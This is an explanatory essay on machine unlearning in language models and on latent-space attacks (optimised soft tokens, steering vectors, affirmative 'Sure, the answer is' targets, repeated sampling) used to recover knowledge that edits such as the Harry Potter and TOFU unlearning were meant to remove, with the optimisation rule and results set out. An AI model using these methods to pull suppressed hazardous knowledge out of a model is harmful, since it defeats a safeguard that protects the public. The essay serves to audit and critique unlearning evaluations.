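# Recovering unlearned knowledge by changing a model's embeddings and hidden states

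## What unlearning promises and how a changed hidden state can test it

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen information. A developer might want a chatbot to lose the plot of a copyrighted novel, the details of one person's life, or technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but keep everything else. The *forget set* contains examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* contains examples of what it should keep. After the edit, the developer usually asks the model questions from the forget set and counts the unlearning as a success if the answers are wrong or evasive.

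Wrong answers are weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, though, because the model may still contain the answer but be blocked from giving it. Several research groups have tried to tell these cases apart by changing the numbers that flow through the model as it runs, without touching the edited weights, and checking whether the lost answers return. How much such a test proves depends on what the experimenter put in, and judging that takes some knowledge of how the model gets from a question to an answer.

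### From a question to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, the token's *embedding*. In Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, an embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-2 7B. At each position, a layer combines information from the vectors for all the tokens so far and outputs a new vector. The vector for a token after a given layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation.

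The last step turns a hidden state into a word. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) writes the final hidden state as R = f(C), where C is the context (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far). A matrix W and an offset b turn R into one score for every token in the vocabulary, V = WR + b. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the program uses those to pick the next token. It then adds that token to the context and repeats the computation. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that the original Llama-2 7B, given "Harry Potter's two best friends are", puts almost all of the probability on "Ron" or "Hermione". The final hidden state must therefore contain the information that distinguishes those two names from some 32,000 other tokens.

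An experimenter can intervene anywhere along this path. They can append vectors that match no real word (soft tokens) to the input. Between layers, they can add a fixed *steering vector* to the hidden states, delete the part of each state that lies along one direction, or swap in the states of a related model given the same text. Any such change made at run time, without changing the weights, is a *latent-space attack*. The word "attack" comes from computer security, but auditors use the same methods to check whether an edit worked.

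Changing a model's embeddings or hidden states requires a copy of the weights or control of the machine that runs them, so a user who can only send text through a chat window can't do it. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) start from openly released models, where anyone who downloads the files can read and alter every activation on consumer hardware. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) instead consider a company that keeps its weights private and unlearns hazardous knowledge before giving customers access. In that setting, only the company, an auditor it gives access to the weights, or someone who steals them could run the attack. Tests that swap in the original model's hidden states also require the original model. Anyone who has that model has no reason to attack the edited one, so these tests are useful only for diagnosis.

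### Why developers unlearn, and what would count as success

Privacy was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as unsettled. Copyright came next, as publishers began to sue the makers of large language models over training text. Eldan and Russinovich give it as their main reason for trying to remove the Harry Potter books from a model. The third motive is hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues argue that a model without such knowledge is safe even when a user gets around its other safeguards. That argument fails if the knowledge is only hidden and a user can bring it back.

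The natural yardstick for "as if it had never learned it" is a model that never did: one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for edits that aim at this. Let D be the training data and F the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the edited model has the same probability distribution as a model trained on D without F. It is approximate if the two distributions differ by at most a tolerance τ, under some stated measure of distance. (The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give slightly different models.)

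Under this standard, a model can fail by forgetting too much as well as too little. A model retrained without a text can still guess some things about it. An edited model that refuses every question about the text therefore looks perfect if unlearning is measured by counting wrong answers, but it is still easy to tell apart from the retrained model.

Retraining sets the standard, but people look for alternatives because it takes so much compute. Pretraining Llama-2 7B took over 184,000 GPU-hours, while Eldan and Russinovich's edit took about one. Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks because retraining removes documents, while people often want to remove concepts. A developer could drop every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model could still draw something very like him. The standard may also be out of reach for methods that use less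 compute than retraining, as *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues. It defines the goal as predictions within a small distance ε of the retrained model's on any generic test set. Even so, the retrained model is the only reference that fixes in advance what an unlearned model ought to do, and a model that never saw the forget set will prove just as useful for judging attacks.

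### What the methods change

Most unlearning methods edit the weights of a model that has already been trained. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO) target the model's outputs. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to lower the probability of the correct answers in the forget set without limit, which easily wrecks the rest of the model. NPO uses a loss whose gradient shrinks as that probability falls, which slows the damage. RMU and LUNAR target hidden states, with RMU moving them toward a random direction and LUNAR toward the states associated with being unable to answer. ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues presented in 2022 in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changes a single fact by making a small edit to one weight matrix. It came from work on understanding and controlling models, and privacy was not one of its aims.

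Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU as a method intended to suppress it. They argue that the methods in the first group also mostly suppress knowledge. The gradient-ascent loss rewards a model for making errors when certain text is in the prompt, but nothing in it rewards erasing the stored link between question and answer. They also report that, after such an edit, the hidden states for questions about forgotten authors form their own cluster, while those for questions about retained authors and about authors the model never encountered stay close together. If the model had really lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors, one would expect the hidden states for questions about them to be close to those for authors it never encountered.

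Three test cases come up often. The first, WHP, is the chat version of Llama-2 7B that Eldan and Russinovich edited to forget Harry Potter. When asked who Harry Potter is, it describes a British actor, writer and director.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Experimenters teach a model about all of the authors, then make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, experimenters know exactly where the model's information about them came from, and they can train a reference model on the retain set alone with little compute. Maini and colleagues score an edit by how strongly the model favours correct over incorrect answers on the forget set, and test statistically whether the pattern differs from the reference model's. On the smallest forget set, all four methods they tried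 produced models that differed from the reference at the usual 5% significance level. On the larger sets, the models that did well at forgetting had become unusable.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%, and a successful edit lowers accuracy toward that level. Yoon and colleagues object that WMDP has no precisely defined forget set and no retrained reference. A low score means that the model has stopped answering correctly, but it doesn't establish unlearning as they define it.

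### Deletion and suppression

*Deletion* means that the information can no longer be recovered from the model's weights or hidden states. *Suppression* means that the information is still in the model but does not reach the output. Bogen and colleagues similarly distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs, and stress that the two goals require different techniques and may be treated differently under the law.

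Reisizadeh and colleagues show mathematically that a hidden state can hold sensitive information that barely affects the output. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Suppose there is a direction v in the space of hidden states for which Wv has nearly the same value for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the state along v then changes all the scores by nearly the same amount, and the output barely changes. Let ε measure how far Wv is from being constant, and let μ be the average position along v for a given piece of sensitive content. The information that leaks through the output is at most ε² times the variance of μ, while the information in the hidden state has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. An edit that drives ε to zero therefore stops the leak through the output but leaves the hidden state as informative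 as before.

The theorem assumes well-behaved random noise and proves only that this can happen. Experiments have to show whether a particular edit works that way. A cruder form of suppression, simple enough to work through by hand, leaves the right answer's score unchanged and gives a different response a higher score.

### Two questions, two models

Suppose a model's final state has three coordinates, which stand for answer A, answer B and "don't know". The model outputs whichever of the three has the largest coordinate. There are two questions, and the right answer is A for question 1 and B for question 2.

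| | Question 1 (answer A) | Question 2 (answer B) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | (2, 0, 5) | (0, 2, 5) | "don't know" to both |
| Deleted model | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 5) | "don't know" to both |

The two models give identical outputs. If we then subtract the vector (0, 0, 5) from every state in both models, the suppressed model's state for question 1 becomes (2, 0, 0) and its state for question 2 becomes (0, 2, 0), so it outputs A and B, which are both correct. The vector cannot have supplied these answers, because it was the same for both questions and had zeros in the places for A and B. The answers were therefore already in the model.

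The same subtraction turns both states of the deleted model into (1, 1, 0), a tie between A and B. No other fixed vector can recover both answers. Adding any vector (a, b, d) gives (1 + a, 1 + b, 5 + d) for both questions, so the outputs are the same and at most one is right. For instance, adding (1, 0, −5) gives (2, 1, 0) and the output A both times. An experimenter who tested only question 1 would mistake this for a recovery.

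To get both answers right in the deleted model, the experimenter needs a separate shift for each question. Adding (1, 0, −5) gives (2, 1, 0) for the first question, and adding (0, 1, −5) gives (1, 2, 0) for the second. The model now scores perfectly even though it contains no knowledge of either answer, because the experimenter used the answers to choose the shift for each question.

So the less information about the answer the perturbation carries, the stronger the evidence that a recovered answer was stored in the model. Suppose there are a hundred such questions, half with answer A and half with answer B. With one fixed vector, the suppressed model answers all hundred correctly and the deleted model answers fifty. With a vector chosen separately for each question, both models answer all hundred correctly, so the score no longer distinguishes them.

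In a real model, two different questions never produce exactly the same hidden state, because they consist of different words. A fixed vector can therefore make the model guess different answers even if it has stored none of them. Some guesses will be right, since an author's name may hint at a birthplace. To account for this, the experimenter runs the same attack on a *never-trained control*, a model that never saw the forget set. Only recovery beyond the control's score points to stored knowledge. Such a control is easy to get for TOFU, because any model that has not yet been trained on the invented authors will do. It is much harder to get for Harry Potter, because almost every large text collection mentions him.

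Failing to recover an answer proves even less than recovering one, because it rules out only the attack the experimenter tried, at the layer where they tried it. Suppose an edit had swapped the first two coordinates, so that question 1 gave (0, 2, 5) and question 2 gave (2, 0, 5). Subtracting (0, 0, 5) would then produce two wrong answers, and subtracting any other fixed vector would still leave at least one wrong. The information would still be there, and swapping the coordinates back would recover it.

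### The same test in trained networks

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, ran something close to the two-question example on small networks that squeeze 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They trained each network to stop reporting one feature, B, while holding fixed the part that forms the four-number state. They then measured the chance that the network scores a random input containing B above one without it, where 0.5 is a coin toss. Over 100 networks in which B shared an axis with another feature, A, but pointed the opposite way, suppression brought the average to 0.505. Restoring one number, the constant that the network adds to B's score on every input, raised the average to 0.815. Since that constant was the same whether or not B was present, it held no information about which inputs contained B.

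The recovery was incomplete. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the networks detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. A second intervention, taking the absolute value of B's score, produced a false recovery. It also made the silent output active again, but the measure fell to 0.159, far worse than chance, because the output now responded most strongly when A was present and B was not. More output on the forgotten subject is a sign of memory only if it is correct, and checking that requires cases where the model should not respond.

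Freezing the first part of the network guaranteed that the information would survive there, so recovering it cannot show that unlearning generally leaves knowledge in place. When Samanta and colleagues trained that part too, at the same rate as the rest, B's contribution to the state shrank to about a hundredth of its former size. Restoring the constant then gave 0.501, and a simple classifier trained on the four numbers did little better, at 0.511. More flexible classifiers still found traces. The same training objective therefore either suppressed the information or nearly deleted it, depending on which weights could change.

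In language models, the closest equivalent of the fixed vector (0, 0, 5) is a steering vector that stays the same for every question. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports a test that uses one such direction per layer, computed from the difference between the hidden states of a separately unlearned model and those of the model before unlearning. Subtracting it in the middle and later layers recovered over half of the performance that the unlearned model had lost on the English forget set, while a control intervention recovered much less. The steering strength was tuned to maximize recovery, which inflates the figure somewhat, but a single direction per layer can hold little of the information needed to answer a whole set of questions.

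Soft tokens can be at the opposite extreme when an experimenter optimises them separately for each question, with the wanted answer as the target. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used soft tokens to make models output strings of random characters that no model could have stored.

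## Optimised embeddings and the model that forgot Harry Potter

An experimenter can also optimise soft tokens without including the answer in the optimisation target. Schwinn and colleagues did this in 2024, in what they believed was the first attack of this kind on an unlearned model. They optimised the tokens to make the model produce the opening words of a helpful reply, then let it generate the fact that came next. Their main test case was WHP, then the only publicly available unlearned language model.

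### Optimising for an opening

The attack appends 1, 5 or 20 soft tokens to the question and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its reply with a chosen phrase. For TOFU, the phrase was always "Sure, the answer is". For Harry Potter, GPT-4 wrote a separate opening for each question, and the experimenters checked by hand that none gave the answer away. When asked about Harry's godfather, the attacked model wrote "Yes, Harry's godfather is none other than Sirius Black", supplying the name itself.

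Each step of the optimisation applies one rule:

e(t+1) = e(t) − α · sign(∇L(F(x ‖ e(t)), y))

Here x is the embedded question, e(t) is the set of soft tokens after t steps, and ‖ joins the two end to end. F is the model with its weights frozen, and y is the target opening. The cross-entropy loss L is large when the model gives that opening a low probability. Its gradient, ∇L, has one entry for every number in the soft tokens (4,096 per token), and each entry measures how steeply the loss rises as that number increases. The sign function reduces each entry to +1, −1 or 0, and the step size α is 0.001. If three entries of the gradient are 0.3, −0.002 and 0, the three numbers change by −0.001, +0.001 and 0. The optimisation starts from the embeddings of a row of exclamation marks and runs for 100 steps, so no number can end up more than 0.1 from where it started.

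The rule comes from *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues. They used only the sign of the gradient so that its size would not matter, and found that successful attacks needed about ten times as many steps without this change. In that paper, they added the perturbation to the prompt's embeddings. In 2024 they appended new vectors instead, because altering the question's embeddings risked overfitting and could degrade the text.

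To score the attack, Schwinn and colleagues gave the model the question, the soft tokens and the opening, let it write another 100 tokens, and searched the result for a keyword such as "Granger". The opening is part of the attack too. On its own, the WHP model tends to start writing about some other book, which is harder to do when the reply already begins "Yes, Harry's godfather is". They do not report how the model does with the opening and no soft tokens, so their results can't separate the effect of the soft tokens from that of the opening.

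### Individual, universal and multi-layer attacks

An *individual* attack finds separate soft tokens for each question. A *universal* attack finds one set, e, that serves for all N questions, by minimising the average loss:

(1/N) · Σ L(F(xᵢ ‖ e), yᵢ)

The universal attack is closer to the fixed vector in the two-question example. Neither kind of attack has access to the answers during optimisation.

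A third variant, the *multi-layer* attack, uses the logit lens to convert the hidden state after every layer, not just the last, into a token. The last layer's token extends the text as usual, and each earlier layer's tokens form a separate string. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers, so each attempt yields 32 strings and counts as a success if any of them contains a keyword. This was meant to catch information that reaches a middle layer but disappears before the end. Layers 1 to 16 contributed nothing, and the last layer produced more correct answers than any other.

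### What came back

GPT-4 also wrote the test, 55 questions with short answers. The original Llama-2 model answered 34.5% of them correctly and the WHP model 3.6%, which works out at 19 questions and 2. The attacks brought the WHP model to between 14.5% and 30.9%:

| Attack | 1 soft token | 5 soft tokens | 20 soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, last layer only | 20.0% | 16.4% | 14.5% |
| Individual, all layers | 25.5% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
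| Universal, last layer only | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.4% |
| Universal, all layers | 30.9% | 30.9% | 25.5% |

The best result was 17 questions, two fewer than the original model. Two older methods, which look for the answer in the intermediate layers without perturbing anything, reached 7.2% and 9.0%.

Without the attack, the WHP model answered that Hermione has no last name because she does not appear in *The Hunger Games*. Under attack, it output "GRANGER" after some emoji and a false start. The attack also changed its answer for Harry's best friends from Sarah and Tom to Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and its answer for the magical sport from "Questing" to Quidditch.

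In the table, attacks with fewer soft tokens work better, and a shared set beats separate ones for each question. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The optimiser is scored only on the opening, but the experimenter wants the words after it. Twenty soft tokens contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, which gives the optimiser enough freedom to force out the opening in ways that spoil everything that follows. One token has only 4,096, and a shared token must also suit 55 different questions, so it can't be fitted to the oddities of any one of them. In support of this, they found that larger perturbations went with less fluent text and fewer correct answers. That is a correlation, but it fits the pattern in the table. The pattern also counts against the suspicion that the soft tokens were supplying the answers, since more tokens could then have carried more information and should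 have worked better.

### A hundred tries against one

The 34.5% and the 30.9% do not measure the same thing. The original model had one try at each question. For the attacked model, Schwinn and colleagues used a *cumulative success rate*. They collected a set of replies Rᵢ to each question i, and gave the question a score δᵢ of 1 if the right answer aᵢ appeared anywhere in Rᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The rate is the average score over the n questions:

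CU = (1/n) · Σ δᵢ

The replies came from different steps of the optimisation, so each question was paired with up to 100 slightly different sets of soft tokens. (The main text of the conference version gives 20 tries, but its appendix and the earlier preprint give 100 for the unlearning experiments, and the results in the two versions are identical.) With 100 tries, the multi-layer attack produced up to 3,200 strings per question to search for the keyword.

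They count this way because sensitive information should not come out even if someone asks repeatedly. That makes sense as a measure of risk, although an attacker with a hundred different replies would still have to work out which one was right. Using it to measure what the model has stored needs more care. If a model has stored nothing about a character and picks at random from 20 plausible first names, one of which is right, each try has a 5% chance of success. The chance of at least one right answer in a hundred independent tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

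To check this, Schwinn and colleagues sampled from the WHP model repeatedly with no soft tokens. They drew 100 replies per question, choosing each token at random from the ten most likely. The temperature setting controls how even that choice is. Near zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time, and at high values the ten tokens are almost equally likely to be chosen. The cumulative success rate was 7.3% at a temperature of 0.1, 23.6% at 1, 27.8% at 2 and 9.1% at 10.

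Plain sampling recovered answers to about 15 of the 55 questions, against 17 for the best attack. The fairest comparison is with the attacks that, like sampling, read only the last layer, and the best of those scored 25.5%, slightly below sampling. With 55 questions, the standard error on each figure is about six percentage points, so none of these differences means much. Anyone who could adjust the temperature and ask each question a hundred times could have obtained most of the reported recovery without changing the embeddings.

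The soft tokens seemed to make a typical reply more accurate. With sampling, an average of 3.6% of replies were correct, the same as the WHP model's score with one ordinary try, so sampling helped only by giving each question more chances. The average was 9.7% for attacks that succeeded in triggering the opening. This comparison excludes failed optimisations and includes any benefit of the opening itself, but repetition alone can't explain why accuracy per try was nearly three times as high.

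Combining the attack with sampling gave 38.2%, or 21 questions, two more than the original model answered correctly. An edit meant to remove knowledge of Harry Potter is unlikely to have added any. The original model would probably also have scored much higher than its 34.5% with a hundred or more tries. Schwinn and colleagues don't report that score, so we can't tell what share of the original knowledge the attack recovered, and their description of the 30.9% as "close to the original model" is too generous.

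### Could the right answers be luck?

Repeated guessing raises the chance of hitting an answer by luck, but only by a limited amount. If a model produces an answer by chance with probability p, then N tries will produce it at least once with probability at most N × p. A hundred tries turn a one-in-twenty chance into a near certainty, but raise a one-in-a-million chance only to about one in ten thousand.

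This matters for Harry Potter, where the experiment had no control model that was never trained on the books. Many of the answers are words that hardly exist outside the books. A model that had never been trained on them might guess that Harry's friend is called Ron, but it would not produce "Quidditch", "Hogsmeade" or "Aragog", even in 3,200 tries. All three appear in the attacked model's sample replies, and none was in the optimisation target. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the WHP model still stores some of what it was supposed to forget, but much weaker evidence of how much it stores.

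Sampling may work because suppression acts mainly on the first word of an answer. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a study of repeated sampling, examined a model that had unlearned a set of news articles, including one that gave the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland as £45.50. After writing the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of only 0.18. When chance selected that digit anyway, the probability of later digits rose as high as 0.86. These figures come from only two leaking replies, but they suggest why an affirmative opening might also help. The edited model seems to go wrong where it begins to answer, and both methods get it past that point.

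### Questions the optimiser never saw

Schwinn and colleagues also optimised a universal attack on some of the Harry Potter questions and tested it on the others. When they optimised on a quarter of the questions, a single soft token recovered the answers to 28.6% of the rest, which implies 13 questions for optimisation and 12 correct answers out of the other 42. Reading only the last layer gave 23.8%. When they used half the questions, the best result fell to 17.9%, or 5 out of 28. They took this as a sign that attacks work better when optimised on fewer questions, but the 28.6% and 17.9% figures each have a standard error of about seven points, so the drop may be noise.

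The held-out result rules out the possibility that the soft token worked by passing on hints that a human reader had missed in the openings for the 13 questions. A hint about Harry's godfather would not help the model name Hagrid's spider. The token's effect must have been general, such as making the model more likely to answer, or making it treat the questions as being about the books. The specific names must have come from the weights or from guessing, and guessing is a poor explanation for names like these.

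The result also bears on a common objection to such attacks. Ren and colleagues call the embedding attack "too powerful" because it can make a model produce nearly any sequence, including knowledge it has never seen. This is true when the target includes the sequence, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test with random strings, but an attack aimed at "Sure, the answer is" may not be able to do the same.

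*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises a similar worry about prompts made of ordinary tokens. Łucki and colleagues had optimised a 100-token prefix on fewer than ten examples, and an unlearned model given this prefix scored nearly 55% on the biosecurity questions of WMDP, far above the level of guessing. The paper takes this gain as a sign that the prefix can inject knowledge. That reading seems less natural, because fewer than ten examples cannot contain the answers to the 1,273 questions in that part of the benchmark, so most of the gain probably came from something the model already had. The paper also says, more cautiously, that it is unclear whether the prompt reactivates knowledge or introduces it. This is easier to accept, since a prefix can carry general cues about a subject as well as specific facts.

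In another experiment, Schwinn and colleagues did use real text as the target, on an ordinary Llama-3 8B model that had not unlearned anything. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from the first Harry Potter book and optimised a universal perturbation to make the model produce the second sentence of a pair when given the first. After fitting it to 527 pairs, they tested it on 100 new ones, and the overlap between the model's sentence and the real one rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They describe this as extracting training data, but the perturbation could have picked up a good deal of the book's style and cast from the 527 pairs, and that alone would produce some overlap. Running the same attack on a book that was not in the model's training data would have shown how much of the overlap came from this.

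### TOFU and the trouble with counting words

The second test case was TOFU. Schwinn and colleagues made Llama-2 7B unlearn the smallest forget set, which covers two authors, using either gradient ascent or gradient difference, which also trains on the retain set to limit damage to the model's other knowledge. Because TOFU's answers are full sentences, they scored the replies with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (a complete match).

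With ordinary prompting, the two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26. Under attack they scored between 0.49 and 0.54, whatever the number of soft tokens, and a universal attack reached 0.52 on questions left out of the optimisation. These are again scores over a set of replies. (The paper describes taking the minimum over the set, presumably a slip for the maximum, since the aim is to find the most revealing reply.)

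A higher ROUGE score does not necessarily mean that a model has recovered any facts. In TOFU, the invented author Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gives the same sentence with "fantasy" instead of "Historical Fiction" gets the genre wrong but still scores 0.8, because it matches eight of the ten words in the reference answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues use this example to argue against scoring TOFU by word overlap.

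A model can also score well without any knowledge of the authors, because the questions contain their full names and the answers tend to repeat the questions' wording. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2 7B scored 0.364 before any training on TOFU. That figure is only a rough guide to the two forgotten authors, because it is an average over a sample of the whole benchmark and uses ROUGE-L, a stricter version of the metric that requires the shared words to appear in the same order. It is still well above 0.28, so part of the rise under attack may only have brought a damaged model back to the level of one never trained on TOFU. A model trained on the 198 other authors would probably score higher still, because it would have learned how TOFU's answers are phrased, and taking the best of many replies would raise the score further. Schwinn and colleagues did not attack such a model. Without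 that comparison, the rise to 0.49 can't show that the facts about the two authors survived, and there are no words like "Quidditch" here that could show it instead.

They also acknowledged that they had not checked whether pushing the model toward an affirmative opening makes it invent more, which "Sure, the answer is" could easily encourage.

For plain sampling, Reisizadeh and colleagues have since run the missing control. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing of k replies:

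leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

When each score S is 0 or 1, this is the expected cumulative success rate after k tries. They used a smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B, and a forget set of 20 authors, and drew 200 replies to each of the 400 questions. A second language model judged whether each reply implied the correct answer, which avoids the problem with shared words.

| Model | 1 try | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
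| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| After gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| After NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| After BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.622 |

The control model in the last row never saw the 20 authors, yet with 128 tries it gave an acceptable answer to about 62% of the questions about them. NPO's score of 0.745 should therefore be compared with the control rather than with zero. It is 0.123 above the control, while the model before unlearning was 0.264 above. Gradient difference is still 0.213 above, so it removed rather little. BLUR-NPO scores below the control, which suggests that it made the model worse at guessing than one that never saw the authors.

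## Soft tokens that can produce any text: the missing control

Chen and colleagues did test soft tokens on a control model that had never been trained on the facts in question, but with a different attack. They optimised the soft tokens to make a model output the answer itself, and found no sign that this was easier on models that had once learned the answer. A model that had never seen TOFU's invented authors stated facts about them as readily as a model trained on them, and the same method could make a model output random characters. They concluded that soft tokens can elicit any information from a model, so they are no use for auditing unlearning.

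### How many tokens each model needs

The audit takes a question x and a known completion c, such as the reference answer in TOFU. With the weights frozen, it searches for soft tokens e that maximise the probability of the whole completion, P(c | x ‖ e). The optimiser starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen real tokens and runs for up to 3,000 steps. If the model still does not output c, the auditor doubles the number of soft tokens, up to 16, and tries again. The score for a question is the number of soft tokens at which the model first outputs c. If unlearning had made an answer harder to extract, the unlearned model should need more soft tokens than the original model.

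Chen and colleagues ran this on chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using TOFU's largest forget set, which covers 20 authors. They tried seven unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and training the model to say it doesn't know. The table gives the average number of soft tokens, with standard deviations.

| Model | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 ± 3.25 | 3.11 ± 3.15 |
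| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 ± 3.35 | 3.21 ± 3.19 |
| Unlearned by training to say "I don't know" | 3.40 ± 3.20 | 3.33 ± 3.09 |
| Unlearned by the six other methods (range of averages) | 3.06 to 3.34 | 3.11 to 3.24 |

The most important result is in the top row, where about three soft tokens made the original Llama-2 state facts it cannot contain, because they concern authors who were invented after its release. (Llama-3 came out after TOFU, so its figure is slightly weaker evidence.) A completion that appears under this attack is therefore no evidence that the model had stored it, whatever the results in the other rows.

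The claim that the models don't differ has weaker support. Chen and colleagues compared them in pairs with t-tests, and the lowest p-value on TOFU was 0.509, for the averages of 2.95 and 3.40 tokens in the Llama-2 column. A high p-value only means that the test didn't detect a difference, and this test could have detected only a large one because the standard deviations are as big as the averages. If these figures describe the same measurements as the test, the p-value implies about 47 measurements per model, far fewer than five runs on all 400 questions would give. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about −0.9 to 1.8 tokens, so the unlearned model might need 60% more tokens than the original, and this experiment would probably have missed the difference.

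The test was also unpaired, so it ignored that all the models got the same questions. Comparing the models question by question would have removed the variation caused by some answers being longer or stranger than others.

A better test might find a difference, but the token count would still be a poor measure because it depends heavily on how long the optimiser runs. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two soft tokens were enough for every completion, so an auditor who ran the optimiser long enough would see almost the same count for every model.

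The Harry Potter part of the audit has no control model that was never trained on Harry Potter. The WHP model needed an average of 4.63 soft tokens with a plain prompt, 6.50 when a blank line followed the prompt, and 4.12 in chat format. Llama-3, which has not unlearned anything, needed 5.61. Chen and colleagues left out the original Llama-2 because they had used it to write the questions. Three difficult prompts that needed all 16 tokens account for much of the average, and the chat figure drops to 1.61 without them. Chen and colleagues also mention that they could get all of the unlearned information in chat format by rephrasing the prompts by hand. That is better evidence of suppression than any of the token counts, as long as the new wording did not give the answers away.

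### Random strings and the room inside a vector

Chen and colleagues dropped the question and used random strings as targets to show that the attack does not depend on stored knowledge. They drew each character from the 94 visible symbols on a standard keyboard, and restarted a run with a new random seed if it stopped improving. One soft token could produce 150 characters, and ten could produce over 400, the longest strings their computing budget allowed. The paper's introduction gives these lengths in random tokens, but the method description and plots give them in characters. This difference matters because a random token from Llama-2's vocabulary carries more than twice as much information as a random character.

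A choice among 94 equally likely symbols takes log₂ 94, or about 6.55 bits, so a random string of 150 characters holds about 983 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, so the string fills 1.5% of it. A short factual answer needs far less. "Historical Fiction" has 18 characters, which would take 118 bits even if they were all random, and picking it from a list of a thousand genres takes only about 10 bits.

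This arithmetic gives the vector's capacity. It doesn't prove that a frozen model can unpack whatever the vector holds, or that an optimiser can find the right vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of the room a model can use. They define the information gained from a vector as the drop in the number of bits needed to encode a text:

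C = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector)

For Llama-3.1 8B, one optimised vector supplied about 4,900 bits for passages from old books and 4,500 for random words. That is around 7% of the vector's nominal capacity, but over four times what the 150-character strings required. One vector could store up to 1,568 tokens of prose or 792 tokens of random words. Fan fiction published after the model's release was as easy to store as the books, many of which the model had probably trained on.

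Kuratov and colleagues found that a model can reproduce a text if the vector can supply the bits the model can't predict by itself. This may explain why the token count didn't distinguish the TOFU models. A model trained on the TOFU authors probably needs fewer extra bits for an answer than one that wasn't. But a 40-token answer takes only about 600 bits even for a model that can predict none of it, so one well-chosen vector can supply the whole answer in either case.

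Their figures use a 99% accuracy threshold and score each token with all the correct preceding tokens supplied. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let Llama-3.1 8B generate freely from such vectors, and it reproduced only about 40% of a 1,568-token passage on average. Errors tend to fall on the first or second token and throw off everything after them. When they lengthened the target one token at a time and required an exact copy at every stage, a single vector could still make the model write out 1,438 tokens of chosen text on average.

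Such vectors also make the model perform worse. Tarasov and colleagues put a vector encoding a passage in front of the passage itself, then asked the model to choose the best of four continuations. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing gives 25%. On a test that required the model to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector had little effect.

### Training the prompt instead of the model

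Chen and colleagues explain their results by comparing the attack to *prompt tuning*, an alternative to ordinary fine-tuning in which a developer freezes the model and trains only a few soft tokens on many examples of a task. The attack does the same with a single example. Its success is unsurprising because the optimiser has trained the soft tokens to make the model produce that answer.

Even if the number of soft tokens doesn't show what a model knows, their contents might. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell soft tokens found on the never-trained model from those found on the TOFU-trained one. It could separate the examples it was trained on but did not clearly classify soft tokens from the unlearned models, so this one test doesn't settle whether the tokens carry a trace of the model's knowledge.

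### An optimiser that never sees the answer

The critique is convincing for attacks whose target is the answer itself. Such attacks would also be of little use for extracting a secret, because the attacker must already know the completion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect that knowing part of it may be enough. Schwinn and colleagues used the target "Sure, the answer is", which doesn't contain the answer, so the vector's capacity matters much less than where its contents could have come from.

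The optimiser computed the soft tokens from only the question, the opening phrase and the model's weights. If none of these contains any information about an author's genre, the soft tokens can't either, however much they can encode. This follows from the data processing inequality, which is the result that processing data cannot add information to it.

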